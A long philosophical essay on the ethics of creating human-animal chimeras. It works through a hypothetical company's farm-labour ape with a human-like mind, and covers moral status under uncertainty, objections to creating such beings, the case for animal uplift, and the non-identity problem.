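Many people who worry about chimeras are less concerned about human cells than about the chance that an animal might acquire a capacity that only humans have. Julian Koplin argues in *Human-Animal Chimeras* (2019) that a capacity doesn't matter morally just because it is unique to humans, or matter less because animals share it. Perhaps only humans can do long division, but nobody's moral status depends on it, whereas the ability to suffer matters and is widespread. If biologists discovered that crows were self-aware, we would have reason to treat crows better, not to care less about self-awareness.

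Fenton and Meynell make a related point about dolphins and whales in *The lure of human-animal chimera research*. People campaign for these animals because the animals form deep bonds, have group traditions and can suffer trauma, not because they are genetically close to us. If this is right, a regulator would do better to ask what the farm-work creature can do and feel, including anything that matters in the mind of an ordinary ape, than to ask how human its mind is.

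The company might instead argue that the creature can't have the status of a child because it was designed for farm work. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reject such arguments with their principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, under which two beings that function in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, even if one came from ordinary parents and a company designed the other. They proposed the principle for artificial minds but support it with human examples. In vitro fertilisation doesn't lower a child's status, and even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. They have a similar principle about the material that makes up a mind. If the creature thinks and feels exactly as a human child does, its status doesn't depend on whether its neurons are human or ape.

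The principle allows that origins can affect moral status. A procedure during pregnancy that left a fetus without a brain would affect the resulting child's status, because the child would have no mind. But the child would have the same status as one who had developed that way naturally.

The example of cloning supports the principle less than it seems to. A cloned baby is human, so someone who thinks that only humans have full moral status can accept the clone and still exclude the farm-work creature. If a species is a lineage, the species view contradicts the principle, because two beings with identical minds could differ in status just because one had human ancestors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's better argument compares judging a being by its origin to the old belief that moral status depends on bloodline or caste. Defenders of the species view then have to explain how relying on human descent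 is different.

### What to do when nobody knows

Unlike the farm-work creature, most chimeras could not tell people about themselves. Their makers would not know which capacities the animal had or which ones mattered to its moral status. They would need some answer early on because, as the bioethicist Robert Streiffer argues, researchers owe more to an animal whose status they have raised.

Julian Savulescu argues in Quartz's *Should a human-pig chimera be treated as a person?* that people should give such an animal "the highest moral status consistent with its likely nature". If it could plausibly have higher cognitive functions, he says, they should treat it as if it does until research shows otherwise. He also says they should raise it humanely, with social contact, and assess its abilities as it develops.

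Social contact matters because a neglected animal may never develop its abilities. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun has used this to play down the worry about research chimeras, arguing that human children become self-conscious only after years of ordinary upbringing, which laboratory animals don't get. *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* objects that if only a being's actual capacities count, the same reasoning could defend infanticide and some forms of child abuse and neglect. Koplin and Wilkinson imagine a health system in 2040 that grows human fetuses with kidneys made from patients' cells and kills the babies minutes after birth. Almost nobody would accept the excuse that the babies had not yet become self-aware. Potential alone can't be enough, since an egg and a sperm together also have the potential to become an adult. But a chimera born with a human-like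 brain is much more like the baby than like the egg and sperm, so the company could not escape its obligations by keeping its creatures from learning to talk.

Savulescu's rule leaves open how small a chance people may ignore. Koplin and Wilkinson imagine another health system in which pigs supply most of the kidneys, but in X% of cases the method fails and doctors kill a human baby instead. Most people would set X very low, and some would insist on zero. With 10,000 transplants a year, even 0.1% would mean ten dead babies. The uncertainty about real chimeras may be different, though, because if there is a 0.1% chance that pigs with human neurons are persons, probably either all 10,000 are persons or none are. The expected number of persons killed is still ten, but the most likely number is zero and the worst case is 10,000.

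The rule would also severely restrict research. Devolder, Yip and Douglas (2019), in *The Ethics of Creating and Using Human-Animal Chimeras*, explain that if a human-pig chimera might have an ordinary human's moral status, researchers could not take its organs, and could use it only in experiments that would be acceptable on human children. They also doubt whether anyone would enforce these limits properly. Savulescu himself has argued that if a disease kills 100,000 people a year, anyone who delays a cure by one year is responsible for 100,000 deaths. He and Koplin repeat this in *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* (2019). Caution can therefore also harm beings with full moral status, so a rule against risking such harm could forbid both doing the research and abstaining from it.

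Koplin and Wilkinson discuss a weaker principle that avoids this problem. It allows people to risk seriously harming beings with full moral status only if no safer course would bring the same benefit. Organ research might pass this test if no other method could end the shortage. The company would fail it, because it could use machines or pay people to hoe.

Koplin and Wilkinson point out that the moral status of ordinary pigs is also uncertain, and that people can eat something other than pork, so anyone who wants precautions for chimeras should also want them for pigs raised for food. They suspect that we are biased about animals we eat. In one study, students who had just eaten beef jerky were more inclined than those who had eaten cashews to deny that food animals deserve moral consideration. A company that depended on its creatures' labour would have a much stronger motive to think of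 them as simple.

Behavioural tests could reduce some of this uncertainty. In one experiment, pairs of pigs looked for food together every day, but only the smaller pig knew where the food was. The larger pig usually learned to follow its partner and push it aside. The smaller pig then began to go to the food only when its partner was far away, out of sight or busy, as if each pig were keeping track of what the other knew. Other pigs have learned to obey symbolic commands, such as one to fetch a frisbee, and to move a cursor to a target with a joystick. Together with the mirror and imitation tests that researchers give to apes, these tests bear on self-awareness, social understanding and language, all on or close to DeGrazia's list. We learn much less from the fact that mice with human glia learn mazes faster, because an animal can learn a maze without any of these abilities.

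The larger pig may have learned only that following its partner leads to food, without any idea of what its partner knew. But the primatologist Frans de Waal warns against the opposite mistake, "anthropodenial", or refusing to see human-like abilities that an animal really has. Koplin and Savulescu recommend testing a chimera in many ways and in different social settings, and not treating one failure as conclusive. The farm-work creature would therefore need tests away from the farm as well as on it. A worker that showed interest only in hoeing might have a limited mind, or might never have had the chance to do anything else.

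## Is it wrong to create one at all?

People could test the farm-work creature only once it existed, and by then it would be too late to decide whether to make it. Besides DeGrazia's argument about apes, critics of human-animal chimeras have relied mainly on four others. Three are weak. The fourth, Robert Streiffer's, is much stronger, but it doesn't show that making such a creature is always wrong.

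### Unnaturalness

The argument that comes up most often in the debate, and that philosophers reject most often, is also the simplest:

1. Making a creature that is part human and part animal is unnatural, because it crosses a boundary between species.
2. It is wrong to do what is unnatural.
3. So it is wrong to make such a creature.

Mules and many garden lilies are counterexamples to the second premise, since they are hybrids and hardly anyone thinks that breeders do wrong by producing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "unnatural" instead means anything involving human intervention, then everything humans do is wrong.

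A defender can claim instead that only some unnatural acts are wrong, but then has to explain which ones. One option is to point to bad effects. For example, researchers have seen a pig virus pass to human cells inside a human-pig chimera. This is a good reason to be careful with chimeras, but an infection would be just as bad if it arose naturally.

Another objection is that crossing species is wrong in itself, often because it offends God. In *Crossing species boundaries*, Robert and Baylis describe one version, in which a perfect God made a perfect world that already contains every possible creature, so making a new one would show that God is not perfect. But if the world already contained every possible creature, nobody could make a new one, and there would be nothing to forbid. Other believers think God left the world unfinished so that people could help complete it. Outside religion,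 the philosopher Paul Thompson found that nobody had given a principled reason why altering DNA is objectionably unnatural when ordinary breeding, computers and modern transport are not.

Some people who think it is wrong to create a new intelligent species appeal to disgust. The bioethicist Leon Kass wrote that repugnance may be "the only voice left" to defend what is central to humanity. Critics reply that racists once claimed to know, just by looking, that interracial marriage was wrong. This shows that disgust can mislead us, but not that it always does. Most of us are sure that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to save five patients with his organs, even though philosophers still can't fully explain how this differs from cases in which it seems acceptable to sacrifice one person for five.

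The difference is that we can explain what the surgeon does wrong. He takes away the man's life and his plans, and violates his right not to be killed. Someone who finds chimeras disgusting can't point to anything similar. Robert and Baylis suggest that a part-human creature may remind people of bestiality, or may disturb them because it falls between categories they care about, as the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work on taboos would predict. If so, the disgust comes from our categories and not from anything that happens to the creature, and people who don't feel it have been given no reason to object.

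### Moral confusion

Robert and Baylis suspect that the real worry behind these reactions is moral confusion. Parents may have a child because they want an heir, a companion for their old age or a tissue donor for another member of the family, but their purpose makes no difference to the child's moral status. For animals, purpose makes a great deal of difference. People treat a rabbit very differently depending on whether somebody bred it as a pet, for meat or for a laboratory. The argument builds on this contrast:

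1. A creature that was neither clearly human nor clearly animal would fit neither practice, so people would not know what they owed it.
2. It would also make them doubt that being human is what matters, and many laws and institutions depend on that belief.
3. It is wrong to cause confusion on this scale.
4. So it is wrong to make such a creature.

Robert and Baylis take "no stance at all" on whether to forbid part-human creatures, though they call moral confusion the most plausible objection to creating them. There is little evidence that this objection explains public opinion. The US Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1987 that people who thought it morally wrong to create cross-species plants or animals mentioned playing God and tampering with nature much more often than unforeseen consequences (8%) or the environment (1%).

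The first premise also overstates how confused people would be. The farm-work creature can talk and understands promises, so most people would probably conclude that it matters a great deal without first deciding what species it is. An early embryo made of half chimpanzee and half human cells would be harder to classify, but it need not change anyone's general beliefs. People who define a brother as a male sibling, for example, keep that definition when they meet an intersex sibling.

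Even if the confusion did occur, it might do some good. Americans slaughter about 9.5 billion farm animals a year, not counting fish, although most of them could eat well without meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people urgently need to re-examine the beliefs behind this, so if a new creature forced them to, that would be a reason to make it. Linda MacDonald Glenn takes a similar view in a reply to Robert and Baylis on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website. She points out that American law already treats companies and even ships as persons, and thinks the clash between our two ways of assigning moral status is a reason to look for a better one.

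These replies are about what society would gain, but the creature might do badly while society was still deciding how to treat it, since someone would have to decide straight away whether it could be sold, caged or experimented on. This risk to the creature is a much better reason for concern than the threat to the social order.

### Human dignity

Philip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy define human dignity as a special worth that comes from capacities such as reasoning, choosing for oneself, complex communication and sympathy. They fear that someone will trap these capacities in an animal's body. Their most extreme example is a monkey or ape with a whole human brain.

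1. It is wrong to diminish or eliminate the capacities that give humans dignity.
2. Anyone who puts the physical basis of these capacities into an animal's body, where they can barely function, diminishes or eliminates them.
3. So it is wrong to make a creature in this way.

The three consider this even worse than torture or slavery, because the maker of a chimera damages these capacities themselves, while a torturer stops his victim from using them.

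The second premise faces a dilemma. Suppose researchers add human cells to an ape embryo. If the ape grows up able to reason, they have given it a capacity it would otherwise have lacked. If it grows up unable to reason, it has lost nothing, because an ordinary ape could not have reasoned either. The researchers haven't diminished or eliminated anything in either case. The dilemma doesn't apply to a surgeon who moves a living woman's brain into an ape, but there the victim is the woman, who could reason before the operation.

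Karpowicz and his colleagues might say that it is wrong to give an animal even part of what reasoning requires if the animal's body can't supply the rest. But adequate blood pressure is part of what reasoning requires. A vet who stitches a mouse's wound restores its blood pressure in a body that will never reason, and nobody thinks the vet has violated human dignity.

They also face the argument from marginal cases, because they believe newborns have human dignity and chimpanzees do not. A column from CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre, avoids this problem by basing human dignity on being made in God's image. But if dignity doesn't depend on mental capacities, it is hard to see why trapping those capacities in an animal's body would be a special offence against it.

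The argument is partly right. The company could give its farm-work creatures the ability to talk and then house each one alone, so that it never had anyone to talk to. This would be cruel because of how the company treated the creatures once they could talk, not because it gave them the ability.

### Streiffer's framework

Streiffer (2005), in *At the Edge of Humanity*, considers experiments in which human stem cells might raise an animal's moral status. He explained his position to the German Ethics Council in a 2010 talk. The outcome he wants to avoid is one in which an animal becomes the moral equal of a normal adult human, and researchers go on treating it like any other laboratory animal. His argument is roughly this:

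1. If someone raises an animal's moral status to that of a normal adult human, people owe it whatever they owe to such a human.
2. It is wrong to raise an animal's status without reasonable assurances that people will respect its new status.
3. Researchers could almost never give these assurances, because respecting the new status would defeat the purpose of using an animal.
4. So almost all research that would raise an animal's status in this way is wrong.

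The second premise is a middle position between two extremes that Streiffer (2010) rejects in *Animal-Human Stem Cell Chimeras and Moral Status*. One extreme is that raising a being's status is always acceptable, because a higher status outweighs any harm that comes with it. John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig suggests this view. But Mill accepted that some people are so unhappy that they would be better off in almost any other position, and a life of pain and confinement in a laboratory might well be that bad.

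Raising a being's moral status isn't always wrong, either. If it were, and if moral status depends on cognitive capacities, it would be wrong to let a baby grow up, or to correct a genetic defect that would have kept a child from ever learning to reason. Existing humans wouldn't lose anything by sharing their status, as members of an exclusive club might if it let in too many people. Parents already create new beings with full moral status every day, in far greater numbers than chimera researchers ever could.

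How people treat the creature afterwards therefore matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two standards for judging this treatment: the life the creature would otherwise have had (the non-moral baseline) and the life others owe it, given its new status (the moral baseline). The same treatment could be good by one standard and bad by the other.

Suppose we could score lives from 0 to 100, and an ordinary laboratory monkey's life scores 10. Researchers add human cells to another monkey, which becomes the moral equal of a person. They grow fond of it and give it a companion, a larger cage and things to do, which raises its score to 30. But a being with its moral status has a claim to a life that scores at least 80. The researchers have left the monkey 20 points above the non-moral baseline of 10, so by that measure it has nothing to complain about, but 50 points below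 the moral baseline of 80.

The encyclopedia defends the moral baseline by comparing the monkey to an underpaid worker. If an employer pays a man $4 an hour for work that ought in justice to pay $12, and the man has no other offers, he is better off with the job than without it. But the employer still treats him unjustly, and cannot defend the wage by saying that he would otherwise be unemployed. By the same reasoning, it is no defence to say that the monkey would otherwise have had an even smaller cage.

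One objection to this comparison is that the employer didn't have to hire anyone. If he could have left the man unemployed without doing wrong, it seems odd that hiring him is wrong when it makes him better off. Similarly, people who think it acceptable to keep an ordinary monkey whose life scores 10 may wonder how it could be worse to produce one whose life scores 30.

I think the best answer is that some choices create obligations. By hiring the man, the employer takes on a duty to pay him fairly, and he can't escape it by pointing out that he was free not to hire him. Similarly, parents who neglect their daughter can't excuse themselves by saying that they could have chosen not to have her. Streiffer calls his condition a principle of procreative ethics, which fits this answer. The answer leaves open the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have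 existed without it.

The third premise is about how laboratories currently work. Researchers use animals mostly because they want to do things that they may not do to people. Streiffer's examples are using unwilling subjects, carrying out risky procedures that won't benefit them, and confining them for life. Animal research committees allow scientists to sacrifice even an animal's most basic interests for almost any valid research goal, whereas human research committees have very strict rules against harming people without their informed consent. Research on a chimera would probably go to an animal committee, or to a human one concerned only with the people whose eggs, sperm or embryos the scientists had used. The chimera could therefore get the wrong protections even if everyone followed the rules.

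If researchers promise to do nothing to a chimera that they would not do to a person, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they could usually do the experiment on human volunteers and learn more about human development and disease. Using the chimera instead would be bad science and arguably exploitation. So there are very few experiments for which researchers both need such a chimera and may use it.

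There might be exceptions. If a scientist wanted to know whether an ape with human neurons could learn grammar, she couldn't use human volunteers instead, and the research might consist only of teaching the animal and talking to it. Streiffer's condition would still be hard to meet, because the scientist would have to give a creature with no community of its own a decent life for decades, long after her grant ran out.

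Very little current research seems to come near this point. Streiffer thinks most of it is unlikely to raise an animal's status, because human cells face many barriers in an animal's body. Researchers can also avoid the problem by ending an experiment early, as Heide and colleagues did with their marmoset fetuses. But if the potential for higher capacities also counts toward moral status, killing the fetus could itself be a serious wrong.

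Streiffer's argument also assumes that ordinary animals have a lower moral status than humans. If they don't, adding human cells to them makes the research little worse than it already was.

The company that makes the farm-work creature has the same conflict of aims as researchers do. It wants cheap labour, but it would have to pay for the education, medical care and old age of a worker with full moral status, and could not sell the worker or put it down when it stopped being useful. If the company accepted these obligations and could be trusted to meet them, Streiffer's argument would give us no reason to object to the creature's existence, but the company would also have much less reason to make one.

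### Is uplift a duty?

Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits, believe we would have a duty to uplift animals if we could do it safely. *All Together Now* (Dvorsky, 2021) bases this duty on John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or psychology. He thought they would play safe and choose the rules that were best for whoever ended up worst off.

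Dvorsky adds that they should not know their species either. Any of them could turn out to be an ape, an elephant or a dolphin in a world run by humans, which he considers one of the worst outcomes. They would therefore want animals to have access to uplift, just as they would want fair opportunities for people with few natural talents. In his view, animals have lost a "species lottery", and it would be hypocritical for humans to enhance only themselves.

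This argument depends on why it would be so bad to be an ape in a human world. Much of the trouble comes from what people do to apes, such as destroying their forests and caging them. Someone behind the veil could deal with this more directly by choosing rules against it. These rules could also protect animals that nobody could uplift. A chicken in a factory farm is probably worse off than a wild dolphin, so a cautious person would worry first about the chicken, which needs more space rather than a better mind.

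James Hughes, the executive director of the IEET, gives a better reason for uplift in VICE's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?*. He asks whether we should help the species closest to us escape their "custodial relationship with humanity". An uplifted ape could speak up for itself instead of depending on humans to uphold its legal protection.

Being able to object is often not enough to protect people. Dvorsky treats the European colonisation of the Americas as an earlier, cultural form of uplift, though he admits it was traumatic. The peoples of the Americas could object, and the colonists went ahead anyway. He also describes about 80 members of the Nukak, a nomadic people of Colombia, who left the jungle in 2006, asked to join the settled population and said that they "could not be happier". They were adults who had tried one way of life and asked for another, whereas no chimpanzee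 has asked for uplift or could understand the offer.

Dvorsky accepts that an animal can't give informed consent, but he argues that we can assume its consent because anyone behind the veil of ignorance would agree to uplift. This doesn't work, because the person behind the veil is an imaginary rational being, and no real ape has agreed to anything. Ronald Bailey gives a better reply in Reason's *Humanizing Animals*. He argues that no human consented to the intelligence he was born with, so we shouldn't need an animal's consent to make it more intelligent.

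Bailey's point is convincing for an embryo, but less so for an adult chimpanzee that already has companions, habits and a rank in its group. We make decisions for beings that can't consent, as when we vaccinate a baby or operate on a dog, but only if the decision is good for them. So the lack of consent doesn't by itself make uplift wrong, but an uplifter must have strong evidence that the animal will benefit. A critic in *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (First Things, 2012) doubts that it would, and asks whether anyone seriously intends to uplift countless millions of animals.

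Dvorsky suggests uplifting a few animals and asking them whether the change was worthwhile. Bailey wonders what we would do if they said they wanted to go back. A favourable answer would be hard to interpret, because it would come from a mind the procedure had produced, and few people would give up the mind they have. Dvorsky concedes that the uplifted animal would in effect be a new person, though he thinks it would remember its past much as an adult remembers childhood. If it is a new person, the procedure may have benefited someone other than the chimpanzee, and if it is the same individual, we will have exposed the first few chimpanzees to an enormous risk without their consent.

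In *Should we enhance animals?* (2009), Sarah Chan makes the more cautious claim that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too. To see why someone might think so, imagine a baby who is about to be born with a condition that will limit him to the intelligence of a chimpanzee. If doctors had a safe treatment, most people would say they should use it. Now suppose the condition is that the baby *is* a chimpanzee. It isn't obvious why this should remove the obligation.

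What is normal for a species is a poor guide to what we owe an individual, as the superchimp case showed. A better answer is that the two babies would live among different companions. The human child loses a great deal by not being able to reason as the people around him do, because he can't take part in their conversation, schools and jobs. The chimpanzee will grow up among other chimpanzees, and a human mind might cut it off from them. This reply is weaker for an ape that lives among humans, and it doesn't apply to enhancements like resistance to disease. Chan's claim is therefore plausible for some enhancements, but it doesn't establish a general duty to make animals as intelligent as we are.

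### Barash's human-chimpanzee hybrid

The psychologist David Barash would welcome the confusion that Robert and Baylis describe. In *It's Time to Make Human-Chimp Hybrids* (Nautilus, 2018), he blames factory farming and other cruelty on the belief that humans have souls and are fundamentally separate from other animals. He hopes that nobody could go on believing this after meeting a creature halfway between a human and a chimpanzee. He would accept either a hybrid or a chimera, though he expects it would be a chimera.

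Barash admits that it might not work. People already know that chimpanzees make tools, grieve and reconcile after fights, and this has done little for the other species that we hunt, cage and eat. He also cites David Livingstone Smith's research on dehumanisation, which found that people can accept that others look human and still believe they are less than human underneath. A writer for UnHerd concludes that people would probably abuse the hybrid as well. Many people who accept evolution eat factory-farmed meat, so belief in a separate creation can't be the only reason factory farming continues.

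The more serious objection is that Barash would be using the creature as a means. He considers that it might be miserable, belonging to neither species, and replies that the lesson for humanity might be "worth the sacrifice paid by a few unfortunates". Making a being for a purpose isn't always wrong. Parents who have a second child partly to provide bone marrow for the first can love both children equally. But it is wrong to accept a being's misery for the sake of a benefit that goes entirely to others, especially when the benefit is as uncertain as it is here.

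Barash also suggests that the creature might not be miserable, and might enjoy writing a poem while swinging from a branch. If it had a good life, the objection would lose most of its force. But the creature could change people's minds only if it were studied and shown to the public, and sceptics would demand proof that it was not a fake. In *David Barash urges scientists to make human-chimp hybrids* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), a critic asks whether scientists would keep it captive for experiments. Streiffer's problem applies here too, because the purpose of making the creature conflicts with respecting it. Barash hopes that it would teach people to treat animals better, but it would need good treatment from its first day, before it could have that effect.

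## Can a creature be wronged by the way it was designed?

If Barash's hybrid were miserable, we could easily say that its makers had wronged it. The question is harder when a creature's life is worth living but its creators could have chosen a better design.

Suppose the company has two breeding plans for its farm workers. The first produces workers with powerful shoulders who develop painful arthritis at twenty. The second produces workers who are weaker but stay healthy. The company picks the first plan because strong workers clear more ground. Years later, a worker whose shoulders hurt every morning hears about the second plan and complains that the company has wronged it. The company could defend itself like this:

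1. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that individual worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. Under the second plan, different apes would have mated and produced different embryos. This worker would never have existed, and some other worker would have existed instead.
3. This worker's life is worth living in spite of the arthritis, so existing is no worse for it than never existing.
4. So the company's choice did not make this worker worse off.
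5. So the company has not wronged it.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, because the healthy worker the company could have made is not the same individual as the one complaining. Most people feel that the company did something wrong, yet each step of the argument looks reasonable.

### Parfit's young mother and Kavka's couple

The problem is best known from the work of Derek Parfit, whose *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984) starts from a fact about human reproduction. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, you would never have existed. Parfit mentions a woman who liked to wonder who she would have been if her parents had married other people, and he points out that the answer is "no one". Almost anything people do can affect who meets whom and when they conceive. Parfit asks how many of us could claim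 we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

He then imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects his whole life, though his life is still worth living. We might tell her that waiting would be better for her child, but if she waited, she would have a different child and this one would never exist. So her decision isn't worse for him.

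Waiting would be better for "her child" only if that phrase means whichever child she has. Parfit compares this to a general who can claim that his side always wins, but only because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, the healthier plan would have been better for "the company's workers" only in the sense that the company would have had different, healthier workers, and none of those now in its fields would have had better shoulders.

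The classic case closest to the farm-work creature comes from Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it, a rich man pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused, they might still have had a child, but almost certainly a different one, conceived at a different moment from a different sperm. Kavka calls what the couple did "outrageous", and hardly anyone disagrees. But by the company's reasoning, the couple did not wrong the slave, who would never have existed without the contract.

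A few philosophers accept this conclusion. David Boonin argues that we misjudge such cases because they are so unusual. In ordinary cases, other people have often made someone with a hard life worse off, and we find it difficult to keep in mind that this isn't true here. The encyclopedia replies that philosophers have clearly understood the distinction since Parfit and still think such choices are wrong. Accepting the conclusion would also permit the company to build any amount of pain into its workers, as long as it settled on the design early enough and their lives remained just worth living.

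### What might be wrong with the company's choice

James Woodward rejects the first step of the company's defence because he thinks we can wrong someone without leaving them worse off, by violating a right. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to face racial discrimination. Similarly, if everyone has a right not to be born a slave, Kavka's couple violated their child's right even though that child could not have had a better life. The farm worker might have a right not to have avoidable pain designed into it.

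Parfit objects that people can waive their rights. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother had been 14 when he was born, and they had both struggled while he was small. But he was now glad to be alive, and he was outraged by the suggestion that she should not have had him. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply that he waived the right. Parfit thinks this would undermine our objection to what she did.

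Corey Katz sees a similar difficulty for T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that we wrong someone if we treat them in a way they could reasonably reject. A person with a bad start in life has a reason to reject the act that caused it. But the same act gave them everything good in their life, so Katz thinks they could reasonably find it justifiable.

The waiver is less convincing when it comes from a designed creature. The man's mother didn't choose how he would feel about his life, whereas the company could design its workers to forgive anything. If a creature waives its rights whenever it is glad to be alive, its creators can escape any obligation by making it glad. The philosopher David Velleman denies that gladness is a waiver even for ordinary children, who he thinks have a right to be born into good enough circumstances. We also don't let people give up certain rights. A court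 would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery, even if he had signed it gladly.

The objection from rights may also apply too widely. Imagine a couple who are slaves and cannot escape. Any child they have will be born a slave, but few people would say that they do wrong by having one. If the only objection to Kavka's couple is that their child had a right not to be born a slave, it applies equally to the enslaved couple. One could distinguish the two couples by saying that Kavka's couple exploited their child, because they took unfair advantage of it for money. The company also profits from its workers' design, so it is much more like Kavka's couple than like the enslaved couple.

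Seana Shiffrin argues that harm doesn't depend on a comparison with how someone would otherwise have fared. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a present for you and it hits you on the head, the gift has harmed you even if it leaves you better off overall. Elizabeth Harman applies a similar idea to birth. An act that brings a child into existence harms the child if it causes pain, disease, disability or death, whether or not that child could have existed without them. By this standard, the company harmed its worker by giving it arthritis.

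One problem with this account is that it makes every birth harmful, since every child will feel pain and eventually die. Another is that a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to repair his heart causes much the same wound as an attacker who does it for no reason, yet we hesitate to say that both have harmed him. If we answer that the surgeon's harm is justified, the company can say that the arthritis is justified too, by a life the worker could not have had without it. But the surgeon prevents something worse, while the gold only makes people richer, and most of us think that nobody may injure us without asking just to make us richer. Creating a creature is more like dropping the gold than like operating, because a creature that doesn't exist yet is in no danger.

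A design can be faulty without causing pain. Suppose the company makes healthy workers that are incapable of friendship. Smolkin (1992), in a dissertation also called *The Non-Identity Problem*, combines the appeal to rights with an idea of what a good life contains. On this view, people have a complaint if the acts that brought them into existence leave them unable to flourish at some stage of their lives. The farm workers could have such a complaint if the company made them content at twenty without planning for sixty, when they would still long to hoe but no longer be physically able to. Bonnie Steinbock defends a related view, on which parents wrong a child if its life falls below a "decent minimum" that includes being able to feel pleasure, to learn and to have relationships with others.

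The difficulty is defining flourishing. Smolkin defends the view on the grounds that earlier people should try to ensure that later people can lead lives the earlier people would consider flourishing. This standard works fairly well when parents and children are the same kind of being. It is riskier when a company designs a different kind of creature, because its directors may sincerely believe that a life of hoeing suits that creature perfectly.

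If we require only a minimum, we also can't object to any life above it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes parents who do something before conception that will make their child blind, and who would probably not have had that child otherwise. The child has a good life, so a theory that requires only a good enough life gives us no grounds to condemn the parents, though many people would. The company is in a similar position if it will only make a worker who lacks some ability.

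Parfit's own answer doesn't require a victim. He suggests that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life than those who would have existed instead. This claim, which he calls Q, explains why the girl should wait and why the company should have chosen the healthier plan.

Parfit also argues that the objection is just as strong when there is no victim. He imagines a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. In the first, doctors would test pregnant women for a condition that causes a disability in their children, and treat it. In the second, doctors would test women before they conceived, and tell those with a different condition to wait two months until it went away. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 particular children will miss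 a cure, but if it cancels the second, no child will miss one, because a woman who waited would have had a different child. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, and he knows more people who agree with him than disagree.

However, Q does not give the farm worker everything it wanted. If the only objection to the company is that it should have made somebody else, it is unclear why the company owes this worker an apology, or even treatment for its shoulders. Q also applies only when the same number of beings would exist either way. The company may say that it would otherwise have bought a tractor, so there would have been one fewer being.

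Answering that reply requires a principle that covers populations of different sizes, and the obvious candidates have bad results. If we should aim for the greatest total well-being, 100,000 workers whose lives each score 1 (a total of 100,000) would be better than 1,000 workers whose lives each score 80 (a total of 80,000), even though the lives in the larger population are barely worth living. Parfit calls this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. If we should instead aim for the highest average, it would be wrong to have a very happy child in a world where everyone else was even happier. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, relies on these unsolved problems to defend making robots that want to serve us.

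None of these explanations covers every case, but we can accept more than one. The company can have a reason to prefer the better design that doesn't depend on there being a victim, and also owe whichever workers it makes a life free of avoidable pain. The appeal to rights is stronger here than in Parfit's example of the girl, because the company gains from the defect and can control how its workers feel about it.

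### Do hybrids escape the problem?

The company's defence depends on its second step, that a different design would have meant a different creature. Parfit admits that his problem arises from "superficial facts about our reproductive system". Someone who makes a hybrid or chimera doesn't have to follow natural reproduction, and can instead change an individual that already exists.

An adult animal is the clearest case. A chimpanzee called Rosie would have existed whether or not a vet put human cells into her brain, so we can ask whether the cells made her life better or worse. That comparison is impossible only if the change is so great that Rosie doesn't survive it, which was one of the worries about uplifting an adult ape. Petersen, who defends creating willing servants, and Bales (2024), who opposes it in *Against Willing Servitude*, both set aside cases in which someone overwrites an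 existing being's desires.

Embryos are a harder case. Parfit describes a theory called the Origin View, on which each person could only have grown from the egg and sperm that he or she in fact grew from. Applied to animals, this view implies that the Kunming monkeys given human genes as fertilised eggs are the same monkeys that would have existed without those genes, since each grew from the same egg and sperm. If one of those genes had given a monkey arthritis, it would have harmed that monkey in the ordinary sense. But someone could also hold that enough genetic change makes a new individual. Petersen describes changing the genes of a fertilised human egg until the result is a different person.

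The Origin View doesn't fit chimeras well, because they grow from more than one pair of cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chimeras describes an experiment in which researchers moved part of the neural tube, the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord, from a quail embryo into a chicken embryo. The resulting chick called like a quail. Most people would probably say it was still the original chick, with a different call. A geep grows from a sheep embryo and a goat embryo combined, and there is no more reason to identify it with one than with the other. If researchers replaced an ape embryo's whole inner cell mass with human cells, no part of the fetus would come from the ape, and it is hard to see how the ape could have survived. Replacing only a few cells would not end the ape's existence, but nobody knows how many would.

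The answer also depends on what kind of thing an ape is. If it is an organism, it was once an embryo, so whatever the researchers did to the embryo they did to the ape. Some philosophers think that beings like us are essentially minds. If apes are too, no ape existed when the embryo was a few days old, and the added cells helped determine which ape would come to exist.

Petersen imagines chemists who can build a complete human-like genome from scratch. They aren't altering an egg that would otherwise have grown into somebody, so there is no earlier individual they could have made worse off. The non-identity problem would apply in full to a species designed this way.

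The farm-work creature is a mixed case. The company gave it a love of hoeing by choosing which apes mated over many generations, and different choices would have produced different apes. The creature therefore can't say that it would otherwise have wanted something else. But its human-like mind comes from stem cells that the company added to an existing embryo. Suppose a technician had two dishes of stem cells, knew that the cells in one carried a mutation that causes arthritis, and used that dish because it was closer. If the embryo survived the procedure as the same individual, the creature can complain that she made it worse off than it would have been with cells from the other dish.

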